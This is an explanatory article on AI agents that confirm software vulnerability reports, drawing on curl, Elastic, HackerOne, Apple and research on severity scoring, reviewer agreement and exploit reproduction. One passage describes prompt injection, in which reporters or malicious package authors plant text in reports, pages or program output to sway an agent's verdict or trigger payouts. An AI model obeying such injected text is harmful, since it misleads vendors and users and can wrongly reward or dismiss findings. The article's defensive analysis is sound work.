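# Language-model agents that confirm vulnerability reports: how they decide, where they are trusted and how they fail

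## What confirming a vulnerability means, and why it was automated

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on someone else's machine. People who find vulnerabilities usually report them to whoever maintains the software, and many companies pay for good reports through bug-bounty programmes. Automated scanners also report vulnerabilities. A claim by a person or a scanner that a system has a particular vulnerability is called a finding, and somebody has to decide whether it is true. Companies now hand parts of that decision to software built on language models, mostly because findings come in faster than people can check them.

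### What a report contains and who handles it

In its bounty guidelines, Apple asks reporters to describe the behaviour they saw, the behaviour they expected, the security mechanism they bypassed and how an attacker might use the flaw. It also wants a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, meaning steps or code that show how to exploit the vulnerability. The minimum is a numbered list of steps that an Apple engineer can follow.

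The reporter may send a vulnerability report directly to the vendor, the organisation that maintains the software, or to a platform such as HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many vendors and employs people to triage reports. Triage means sorting reports by validity, scope, duplication and severity. Triage includes confirmation, the step in which a person or program decides whether the finding is real.

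Once software does the checking, it also matters who the scanned party is. The scanned party is whoever controls the code, website or package under test, and therefore the text it returns. In a bounty programme, this is normally the vendor, who wants an honest answer. But when a scanner examines packages from a public registry, the author of a package may be the attacker.

The open-source project curl, a tool and library for transferring data with billions of installations, shows how much work confirming vulnerability reports can take. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's founder, describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers. One of them usually answers a new report within the hour. Assessing the report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven. The team dismisses most reports. If it confirms a vulnerability, it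 follows curl's disclosure policy by writing a fix, drafting an advisory, assigning a CVE (a public identifier that lets users and tools track a specific vulnerability) and announcing the flaw with the release that contains the fix.

### Four tests inside the word "real"

"Is it real?" bundles together four questions.

- **Existence:** does the system behave as the reporter claims?
- **Boundary:** does the behaviour give someone access or control that the system should deny them?
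- **Scope:** does the programme cover the affected product?
- **Novelty:** is this the first report of the flaw?

Under its eligibility rules, Apple rewards only the first complete report of an exploitable bug, requires a reliable way to reproduce it, and rejects reports about other companies' products.

In an invented example, a customer of an online print shop reports that any logged-in customer can read other people's invoices by changing a number in the page's address. A checker at the shop logs in, changes the number and sees an invoice under a stranger's name. But it is a specimen invoice that the shop shows to everyone on its help page, and every other number returns an error. The behaviour exists, but it exposes nothing private, so the report fails on the boundary. A checker who stopped when the invoice loaded would have given a false confirmation, a verdict that a vulnerability is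 real when it is not.

Even if the invoice does belong to another customer, the report can still fail on scope or novelty. It fails on scope if the invoice pages run on a payment company's servers that the shop's programme excludes, and on novelty if someone else has already reported the same flaw. Customers are just as exposed in both cases, so readers can learn very little from a report's closure until they know which test it failed. The checker might also try one number, get an error and give up when the next number would have worked. This is a false dismissal, a verdict that a vulnerability is not real, or not worth attention, when it is.

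In practice, much of the disagreement is about the boundary between ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 cases that were not bugs, and 1 finding whose suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to remove. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, and 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. A checker that tested only whether the reported behaviour occurs could have confirmed all 41 as vulnerabilities, including the 36 ordinary bugs.

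The boundary also depends partly on policy. curl's maintainers had been raising the threshold for their lowest severity level, and a team using the older threshold might have accepted more than five. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that they did this because AI models keep finding odd combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. He added that the team cannot dismiss everything minor, because the CVE system has an appeals process and if curl refuses an identifier to a true vulnerability, someone else will issue one.

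Other reports describe bugs that do not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in October 2026, includes a report that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened. The report's debugger session was also invented, so its output was part of the claim and not evidence for it.

### What makes a checker an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The program gives the model material to read and a list of tools, which are operations the program will carry out on request, such as fetching a page, running code in a test machine, searching old reports or changing the status of a ticket. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model picks the next step. This repeats until the model gives a verdict or the program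 stops it.

An example of an agent under this definition is a triage bot that reads the print-shop report, logs in to a test account, requests the invoice, looks at what comes back and closes the ticket. A scanner that matches code against fixed patterns is not an agent, and neither is a chatbot that summarises a report for a human reader. Unlike the scanner, the triage bot can handle a report nobody wrote a rule for. The drawback is that its next action depends on text that other people wrote.

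That dependence makes prompt injection possible, in which the material a model reads contains text that the model follows as an instruction. The operator's instructions and the material under examination both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. This is a problem for a confirming agent because the people who supply the material often care about the verdict. A reporter who wants a reward writes the report. The scanned party controls the pages, files and program output that the agent sees while testing, and a malicious package author wants the package to be judged clean. An injection can therefore push the verdict in either direction. If the agent has tools that pay, publish or change things, an injection can also lead to actions unrelated to the verdict.

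### The volume of reports

curl has published the most detailed figures on what happened to human triage. In earlier years more than 15% of its submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the share fell below 5%, as Computer Weekly reported in *Vulnerability reports*. Stenberg also told the magazine that bad reports used to be easy to spot, whereas the new ones were long, detailed and plausible until someone had spent time on them. The bounty, which dated from April 2019, ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

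People still repeat the 5% figure, but it was out of date within months. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that junk reports had stopped being a problem and that the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%. The number of reports had not gone back. In a May post that Willison (2026) excerpted in *The pressure*, Stenberg put it at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Setting curl's 2024 intake at 100 shows what these rates mean together:

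| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | about 15 | about 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | under 5% | under 10 | over 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 | 340–425 |

The quality of reports recovered, but the workload still grew. The team had four or five times as many vulnerabilities to fix as in 2024 and four or five times as many reports to reject, each of which now took longer to recognize as invalid.

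Stenberg (2026) recorded in *Daniel's week* that the team received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one. If three people spend four hours each on a report, which is towards the low end of the range he gives, seven reports take 84 hours, or more than two full-time working weeks.

Stenberg attributes the better reports mainly to better tools rather than the end of the bounty, even though the bounty ended in January and the improvement showed by March. He wrote this in a LinkedIn post that Elektroniktidningen quoted in *New problem*, and pointed out that many other projects had seen the same change, including ones that do not use HackerOne. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. With many people using better tools, duplicates also increase, and the article describes the same flaw being reported several days in a row.

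HackerOne's own figures fit this account. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Tony Lee, the company's head of operations, dates the surge to February 2026, when more advanced models came out. The third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest on record, 130% above the same quarter a year earlier and 22% above the second quarter. Kara Sprague, the chief executive, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that since January 2025 submissions to bounty platforms have grown by a factor of 2.8 and valid reports by a factor of 1.9, which implies that the valid share has fallen by about a third. Part of that fall may be temporary, since she also said that a growing share of reports is still waiting for more information or a final decision. She would not estimate how much of the growth comes from AI, because a finished report rarely shows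 who or what wrote it.

### Rationing, and the case for automation

Vendors first tried to limit the reports they received. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its team could handle. It began to require a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a reporter's past submissions, as it announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). At first, newcomers with no score could still send a few reports. From 19 February, they had to contact the team by direct message instead.

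Node.js also stopped paying for reports, but for a different reason. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes the decision to the pause of the Internet Bug Bounty, the donation-funded pool that had paid its rewards. Report volume still contributed indirectly, through the Internet Bug Bounty's pause. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them.

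curl chose publicity. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked reporters to file anything below high severity, which covers over 90% of past submissions, as a public issue where outsiders can help to assess it. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a slightly longer window, and says that the team saw no way of avoiding it.

In June 2026, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher may have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period, as 9to5Mac reported in *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Bynario, a seven-person security company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), one was an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, and the cap stopped the company from reporting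 it. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story.

It is unclear which flaw the cap held back. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, identifies it as CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing. But according to Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd bugs*, Apple patched that flaw on 27 July. That was about a week before the press coverage, so the blocked exploit may have been for a different flaw.

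Quotas and reputation scores filter reports by sender, so a good report from a newcomer, or from someone who has found many vulnerabilities, is held up with the bad ones. The basic case for automation is that if a machine can examine every report, nobody has to guess from the sender's record which ones deserve a look. HackerOne has partly automated this work. Its agents sort and summarise reports, help to validate them and, since the summer of 2026, close the clear-cut ones. Apple is more cautious and uses AI to help with the backlog, but a person still verifies every report, as Digital Trends noted in *AI is finding Apple security flaws*.

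### The order of decisions

An automated confirming step can involve up to four decisions, each taking more work than the last. In the print-shop case, the agent first uses the text to decide whether the shop has such a page, whether the programme covers it, and whether someone has already reported it. This takes little work and can settle scope and many duplicates, but it cannot show that a stranger's invoice actually appears.

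To confirm the report, the agent has to reproduce the attack, which means carrying it out again in an environment the checker controls, here a copy of the shop with two test customers. To prove that the attack worked, the shop can plant a canary, a hard-to-guess string, in one test customer's invoice, and ordinary code can check whether the other customer's session returned it. Apple's Target Flags, which reporters capture to prove how far an exploit reached, work similarly.

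The remaining step is to act on the verdict by closing the report, paying the reporter, waking an engineer or publishing an advisory. An agent that only recommends a verdict does not need permission to do any of these. If it has that permission, anyone who deceives it can trigger these actions.

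## Deciding from the text of a report

A checker can reject many reports without running any code. The report, the product's documentation and past decisions often show that the behaviour is intentional, or that the attacker would already have to be an administrator.

Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, has automated this reading. *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026) describes a pipeline in which Anthropic's model Claude analyses each report in eight stages, and a separate run of Claude then reviews the analysis. Neither run executes any code. HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first and passes on only those it marks for validation, yet Elastic still rejects about 70% of them at this point.

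### One report through eight stages

In an invented example, a researcher reports a server-side request forgery in Elasticsearch. This kind of flaw lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, including machines on a company's network that the attacker cannot reach directly. The researcher logged in as an administrator, used the function that copies data from another server, pointed it at an internal machine and received a short status message. The researcher claims a CVSS score of 8.6 out of 10 and warns that the flaw could expose all internal data.

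| Stage | What the model decides | Result for this report |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the researcher claims, and about which product and version | Request forgery in Elasticsearch, exposing internal data |
| Validity | Whether this is a security problem or a misunderstanding of the product | Depends on the cluster's settings |
| Realistic attacker | Who could do this, and what they would gain | An administrator, who reaches one internal machine |
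| Product | Whether Elastic maintains the product and still supports the version | Yes |
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is, scored afresh | 4.1 |
| Feasibility of reproduction | Whether software can set up a test, and in what environment | Yes, with the same settings |
| Recommendation | Reproduce, accept as theoretical, reject or ask for more information | Ask for the settings |
| Self-challenge | Whether the analysis copied the report's framing or departs from past decisions | Deletes "all internal data", which the summary had repeated as fact |

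A security engineer who disagrees with the recommendation can see which answer led to it, which would be much harder if the model had read the report once and returned a single word.

The eight stages don't include a search for duplicates, which HackerOne's agents run when a report arrives (Singh and Prins, *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, 2026). But a duplicate search can only find what somebody recorded, and developers fix many vulnerabilities without reporting them publicly. If a language model presents one of these old vulnerabilities as a new discovery, there may be no public record to contradict it, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026).

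### The attacker and the product

Kakavas considers the third stage the most important. Asking whether someone could theoretically exploit a flaw lets almost everything through, so Elastic's instructions put three narrower questions to the model:

1. Who is the realistic attacker: an anonymous visitor, a logged-in user, an administrator?
2. Does that person already have equivalent access by legitimate means?
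3. Does the attack need a setting that is off by default?

The model then classifies the flaw as exploitable, constrained (a real bug with demanding prerequisites) or theoretical. In the invented report, the attacker is an administrator of the search cluster, which does not entitle them to query the payroll server next to it. The attacker therefore gains something, and "constrained" is a reasonable answer. If the attack had only revealed data stored in the cluster, the answer to the second question would be yes, since an administrator can read that data anyway. If any logged-in user could send the same request, the flaw would be "exploitable". *OpenAnt* (2026), an open-source scanner, applies a similar test to its own findings by having a model simulate an attacker with realistic capabilities.

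Several Elasticsearch features send requests to other servers by design, including the one that copies data from a remote server. Under Elastic's rules, this is a vulnerability only if the request gets past a security control, such as the list of permitted addresses, or if a non-administrator can trigger a request they shouldn't be able to make. Elastic should reject the report if the administrator had put the internal machine on the list, because the product was then following its configuration. If the machine was not on the list, the researcher has bypassed a control and Elastic should reproduce the attack. The report could read the same in both cases, so the model has to ask for the settings.

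Elastic has similar rules for other types of report. A single crafted request that crashes the server is a valid bug, but overwhelming the server with thousands of simultaneous requests is out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe this second kind of attack. Elastic also doesn't treat source code or version numbers as secrets when the product is open source.

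A general-purpose model does not have this knowledge. Nitu came to the same view in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* after building a triage skill at Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. A skill is a set of written instructions that a model loads for one kind of task. Nitu argues that paying for a stronger model cannot replace knowledge of the product, and that this knowledge must stay current because a model using outdated instructions gives confident wrong answers about the current product.

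Adding rules does not always help. Elastic found that new rules made the model give less weight to existing ones, so Elastic had to reorganise the rules.

The model also receives the historical acceptance rate for each type of vulnerability. Some types have rates in the single digits and others above 50%, and a report of a rarely accepted type needs stronger evidence. Kakavas credits these rates and the rules around them with the largest gains in accuracy. But requiring stronger evidence for rarely accepted types can also lead the model to dismiss valid reports. When Elastic ran the system on its full history of reports, the system was too sceptical of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. And if human triagers wrongly rejected reports of a certain type in the past, the acceptance rate for that type is too low, which biases the model against it.

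### Severity and the reporter's framing

CVSS turns eight ratings into a score by a fixed formula. The researcher's 8.6 rests on the assumptions that the attacker needs no account, that the attack reaches a system outside Elasticsearch's authority, and that it exposes everything confidential there. Correcting these one at a time shows how much of the score they account for:

| Attack as rated | Score | Level |
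|---|---|---|
| As the researcher claims | 8.6 | High |
| Attacker needs administrator rights | 6.8 | Medium |
| Attacker also learns only limited information | 4.1 | Medium |
| Effect also stays within Elasticsearch's own authority | 2.7 | Low |

The last correction is debatable because someone else plausibly controls the internal machine, which is why the eight-stage analysis stopped at 4.1. That one disputed rating decides whether the flaw counts as medium or low. Elastic's instructions warn the model about all three errors: setting privileges too low, wrongly changing the scope, and inflating impact to the theoretical maximum.

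When models misjudge severity, they mostly overrate it. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, where vendor and researcher had agreed on the severity. With prompting alone, the best result was 49.6% of reports rated correctly, while answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

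Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely provide. In one case, the researcher showed that an attacker could overwrite files and added that this might allow further attacks. The agreed rating recorded no loss of confidentiality because the attack disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating put the loss at High. Server-side request forgery was among the hardest types of vulnerability to score because its severity depends on which internal services the request can reach, and few reports specify them.

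Most of the models in the study are old, including GPT-4o, but Feng and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One report showed that a website let users change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed, and scored the flaw at 6.1. After a rewrite that separated the demonstrated effect from the claimed consequences, it scored the flaw at 4.2. The published scores for the same flaw were 8.1 from Huntr and 3.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, so it is hard to say which of the model's scores was wrong.

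A vendor could build that separation into its submission form by adding a field for claimed consequences that the model does not score. The drawback is that a reporter whose reward rises with severity would then know which field to exaggerate. An easier fix is to let the model choose the eight ratings and have ordinary code apply the formula. Two of the older models scored a flaw at 9.8 when the formula gives 10.0 for the ratings they chose.

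Inflated severity is one effect of framing bias, the tendency to adopt a report's description instead of forming an independent view. Kakavas calls framing bias the biggest source of wrong triage decisions by both people and models. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's language without checking it.

Even a short label can have this effect. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models code along with outside cues, such as a note that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. The cues influenced all eight models. They mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and did little to help it tell vulnerable code from safe code. A reviewer that sees the first verdict before forming its own is in much the same position.

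### A second opinion

Elastic therefore hides the first analysis from its reviewer until the reviewer has read the original report and scored the severity itself. The reviewer is also Claude, working from a separate skill. It then checks whether the assumed attacker makes sense, whether the analysis applied Elastic's product rules, whether it copied the researcher's wording or matched the researcher's score, and whether the recommendation fits the acceptance rate for that type of flaw. It can agree, adjust particular ratings or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and a security engineer receives both sets of reasoning.

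In Elastic's validation tests, the review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases. Some were inflated scores or severities taken from the researcher, and others were overlooked rules, such as the one on request forgery. In the invented example, if the first analysis had accepted the score of 8.6, the reviewer's 4.1 would make the discrepancy visible. The reviewer doesn't see the first analysis, which keeps the first run of Claude from influencing the second, but both runs read the researcher's report, so an error in it could still mislead both.

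In July 2026 the US bank Capital One released VulnHunter, an open-source tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities. According to the bank's *Announcing VulnHunter*, the tool tries to disprove each finding by looking for false assumptions, gaps in the attack path and conditions that would stop the attack. It shows developers only the findings it fails to disprove.

The instructions for this step are public. According to *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*, the verifying model must list every candidate with a verdict, so that none is left out. It may call a candidate false only if it cites the file and line that show why. The instructions also state that about 50% of candidates have historically been false positives, but Capital One's repository contains no data for this figure.

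VulnHunter's verifier is given the conclusion it has to disprove, so it does not provide the independent view that Elastic wants from its reviewer. It is better suited to exposing a weak argument, because it has to look for the missing step. Telling the model to disprove findings, and that half of them are false, also makes it more likely to dismiss real vulnerabilities. Requiring it to cite a file and line counteracts this. Under that rule, an agent could reject the invented report as intended behaviour only by pointing to the entry in the list of permitted addresses.

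Splunk has adopted nearly that rule for incoming reports. Nitu's skill may call a report a duplicate only if both reports share the same root cause and affected operation, and may call behaviour intended only if documentation, source code, configuration or a running system confirms it. Without such proof, the result stays incomplete. When the skill checks code, two AI reviewers work separately, on different models where possible, and the skill compares their findings only after both have finished. In code audits at Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, one set of agents tries to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent then checks every finding against the source code again.

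A person can also provide the second opinion by arguing with the agent. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer who triages 20 to 40 reports a week describes repeatedly challenging whatever conclusion the agent reaches. Usually this ends in a long explanation of why the report is invalid, which goes back to the reporter. More rarely, the agent convinces him that the vulnerability is real. He now demands much more evidence than he used to, after accepting reports that he should have questioned.

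### Mistakes that survive review

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) ran a month-long search for flaws in widely used software, using agents instructed to refute one another's findings. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. The attack works only if the software responds differently when an altered message happens to have valid formatting.

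In all ten reviews, the agents assumed that valid formatting meant the software had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid formatting produces a wrong key, which fails a later check. From outside, this looks the same as invalid formatting. A fresh agent exposed the error with a short test. It compiled OpenSSL and ran three cases, and the supposed difference between valid and invalid formatting did not appear.

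Agarwal's agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for a better attack route, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received a CVE. The arguing helped most consistently with severity, where the critics lowered the score in 8 of 9 cases. All of these results come from one operator, who changed the method as he went and never tested its parts separately.

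Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each give the wrong verdict on 20% of reports. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of reports, or 40 in every 1,000. If their errors have a correlation *r*, the share becomes 0.04 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8, which is 74 reports in 1,000 at a correlation of 0.21 and 120 at 0.5. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers who are both wrong give the same answer, so a rule that calls in a person when they disagree would miss all of these reports.

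The correlation of 0.21 is the average that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured among ten language models acting as judges. They calculate that the ten judges together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Two runs of Claude are probably more correlated, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, share substantially more errors. It also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, so better models will not necessarily make their agreement more informative.

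Using a different model for the review may therefore help, but the evidence is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. In Agarwal's search, critics from a second model family rejected about five candidates that had survived every earlier review, roughly 3% of all rejections.

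### Who acts on the verdict

HackerOne's agents close clear-cut reports by themselves when they are spam, duplicates, merely informative or not applicable. These make up close to 50% of all volume. Lee says that HackerOne introduced automatic closure in steps, only after the agents proved more accurate than its baseline, and that they match or beat its human analysts on these simpler verdicts. HackerOne has not published the comparison. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, it goes back to a person, and the vendor can reopen any report. By default, the agents cannot pay a bounty or change a programme's scope without human oversight.

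The argument for this policy is that it gives people more time for the reports that need them. In October 2026, when volume was just below its September peak, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Researchers also hear back sooner. The first automated review usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's documentation. Under the documented rules, the agent may not override an analyst's judgement of whether a report is valid, but this gives little protection to a report that the agent closes by itself, because no analyst has judged it yet.

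Automatic closure can dismiss valid reports without anyone noticing. If agents close 500 of every 1,000 reports and are wrong about a hypothetical 2% of those, they dismiss 10 valid reports. If half of the affected researchers comment, a person sees five of those reports, and the other five stay closed unless the vendor happens to look. Lee writes that researchers "spoke up when they disagreed with a decision" and that their feedback was one of the biggest reasons accuracy improved. He does not say how many of the disputed decisions were automatic closures or how many HackerOne reversed.

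Researchers who still disagree can ask HackerOne for mediation. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* sends them there because GitLab's support staff cannot overturn a triage decision. The option to appeal also attracts people whose reports are invalid. The maintainer in *Adventures in Nodeland* complains that reporters, and increasingly AI agents, escalate such reports until someone gives in.

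A platform that closes reports automatically has to repeat its accuracy tests whenever it changes models. In HackerOne's own comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly every real vulnerability but raised many false alarms, while Opus 4.7's positive verdicts were much more likely to be right.

HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, said in October that AI was triaging 70% of its submissions "fully autonomously" and that it aimed for 85% by the end of the year (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). It was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, so 70% would be about 4,270.

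It is unclear what "autonomously" covers. HackenProof offers vendors manual, AI or hybrid triage, and its *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* recommends the hybrid, in which analysts confirm every decision. The AI option is a "first-pass validation" that filters out spam and duplicates and suggests a severity. The 70% might refer to that first pass, or to vendors who chose the AI option. Some vendors may also automate more than their plan suggests. Horlan's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes a connection that lets an AI assistant change a report's status, set its severity and post comments through a triager's login.

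At Elastic, a security engineer decides what to do with every report that reaches the company's pipeline. The software writes an internal comment with the analysis, the reviewer's objections and any test results. Kakavas is not comfortable with AI closing bounty reports by itself, and argues that when a person decides, the system's accuracy affects efficiency but not safety.

The policy is practical at Elastic's size. The company received 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and at 30 to 60 minutes each, reading them unaided would take 695 to 1,390 hours. If the internal comment cuts the time to five minutes per report, the total falls to about 116 hours. At HackenProof's volume, five minutes per report would take 508 hours a month, or about three people working full time.

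Kakavas's argument about safety depends on what the engineer can notice in those few minutes. Elastic's AI reviewer has to reach its own verdict before it sees the first analysis, but the engineer starts from a finished verdict and the reasoning for it. An engineer who tends to accept that verdict will let through errors that both runs of Claude made. One remedy would be to have engineers judge a random sample of reports before opening the comment.

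At Splunk, Nitu limits each session to three tickets, partly because unsupported details are easier to spot in a small batch. The ticket shows the evidence and any gaps in it alongside the verdict. When the evidence meets its requirements, the skill now posts its verdict to the internal ticket without waiting for approval. People still decide on bounties and communicate with researchers.

Nitu says in one passage that a person still reviews the evidence and can change the verdict, but in another that people "review exceptions". If people review only exceptions, nobody looks at a wrong verdict that the skill rates as well supported until it affects a bounty or a researcher objects.

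## Reproducing the attack

The analysis of the invented Elasticsearch report ended with a request for the cluster's settings. If the researcher sends them and the internal machine is not on the list of permitted addresses, the researcher may have bypassed a control. Somebody then has to reproduce the attack, because further reading will not show whether the server actually sent a request to that machine.

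### From a report to a test

The agent first chooses which version of the product to test. Testing the researcher's version shows whether the report was accurate, and testing the newest supported version shows whether customers still need a fix. The configuration has to match the researcher's, which here means an administrator's account and a list that leaves out the internal machine.

Next the agent builds the environment. This report needs two machines, because a server on its own has no internal machine to reach. Before attacking, the agent should check that the administrator can log in and that copying data from a permitted server works. Otherwise a mistake in the settings could block every request and make a real flaw look like a false report.

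The agent then follows the researcher's steps and reads the result. The short status message in the report is weak evidence, because the server might return a similar message when it refuses a request. A log entry on the second machine showing that the request arrived is much stronger evidence.

Elastic keeps six ready-made environments for reproducing attacks, each with a different combination of its products. The analysis determines which one starts on a fresh virtual machine. A separate container runs the researcher's steps for at most five minutes, and Claude interprets the output. The virtual machine always shuts down after 30 minutes. Elastic has not yet automated the reproduction of the more complex attacks that need a web browser.

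### Elastic's funnel

Each reproduction costs Elastic between $0.80 and $4.90, compared with $0.50 to $1.15 for the analysis. Claude accounts for most of the cost. About half of the reproductions confirm the finding.

It is less clear how many reports get this far, because Elastic's post gives two shares that do not agree. Its cost table has reproduction running on about 30% of reports. A later passage has it running on about 40% of the reports that pass analysis. Since the analysis rejects about 70%, that would be 40% of the remaining 30%, or 12% of all reports. For 100 reports, the two versions look like this:

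| | Reproduction on 30% of all reports | Reproduction on 40% of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at analysis | 70 | 70 |
| Pass analysis | 30 | 30 |
| Reproduction attempted | 30 | 12 |
| Confirmed | 15 | 6 |
| Cost of analysis | $50–115 | $50–115 |
| Cost of reproduction | $24–147 | $10–59 |
| Total cost per report received | $0.74–2.62 | $0.60–1.74 |
| Total cost per confirmed finding | $5–17 | $10–29 |

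Elastic's headline figure is $2 per report, which can be an average only if reproduction runs on 30% of reports. But the workflow skips reproduction when the analysis needs more information or the AI reviewer disagrees with it, and the analysis can also accept a finding as theoretical. Some reports that are not rejected should therefore never be tested, so 12% is a more plausible share than 30%. The 30% may count every report that the analysis did not reject.

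Anyone using these figures to plan a similar system should allow for both. At 12%, another 18 reports in every 100 pass the analysis and reach an engineer without a test result. The figures cover only reports that have passed HackerOne's own screening.

### When the report has no steps to follow

Elastic's agent starts from a researcher's description of the attack. A scanner's finding may contain only a type of weakness and a place in the code, in which case the agent has to work out the attack itself. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for web applications. The system receives the suspected weakness, a file and line range, the application's source code and a running copy to attack. Security testers call this a grey-box test, as opposed to a black-box test, in which the attacker has only the running application.

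AXE divides the work between agents:

- The Strategist decides how an attacker might reach the suspected code and writes a plan.
- The Explorer reads the source code to answer the Strategist's questions, such as which checks a request has to pass.
- The Exploiter sends requests to the running copy and records the responses.

After each attempt, a separate program tests whether the attack had its intended effect. If it didn't, the Strategist revises the plan, for up to five rounds. Once an attack succeeds, another component writes up the steps for the developers.

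One vulnerability in a WordPress plugin let visitors register as administrators. AXE's first attempt to exploit it failed. The Explorer then found from the code that the registration form required a one-time token and several other fields, and a revised attempt created an account. The separate program confirmed that the account had administrator rights.

Sajadi and colleagues tested AXE on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. They compared AXE with a single agent that had the same information and tools, and with several black-box systems, including a version of AXE without the source code or the hint.

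| System | Reproduced on first attempt | Reproduced within five |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 40 (25%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Single agent, same information | 6 (15%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| AXE as a black-box system | 3 (7.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| T-Agent, black-box | 3 (7.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| AutoGPT, black-box | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (10%) |

The source code and the hint clearly helped. AXE reproduced every vulnerability its black-box version did, plus eight more. If the extra information made no difference, all eight would favor the same version about one time in 128. The evidence that dividing the work between agents helps is weaker. AXE reproduced five vulnerabilities that the single agent missed, and missed none that the single agent reproduced. If dividing the work made no difference, all five would favor the same system about one time in 16.

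The 30% figure is weak evidence of how well current systems perform. Sajadi and colleagues ran all their agents on GPT-4o, an old model. They chose it partly because its training data ended before these vulnerabilities became public. A newer model would probably do better, but it might also reproduce published attacks from its training data. On the other hand, the agents received unusually good hints, because the researchers had located each flaw by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits.

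Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of AXE's 28 unsuccessful cases and traced 19 to the Strategist, which plans the attack. A case could have several causes. In 15 cases, AXE misunderstood what the vulnerability allowed, for example by assuming a login requirement or a defence that did not exist. In 11 it attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it missed a precondition such as a login or a setting. In one case, the flaw could be reached only after an earlier request had loosened the application's restrictions. The responses showed that the configuration was blocking the attack, but the Strategist kept ordering the same direct attempt.

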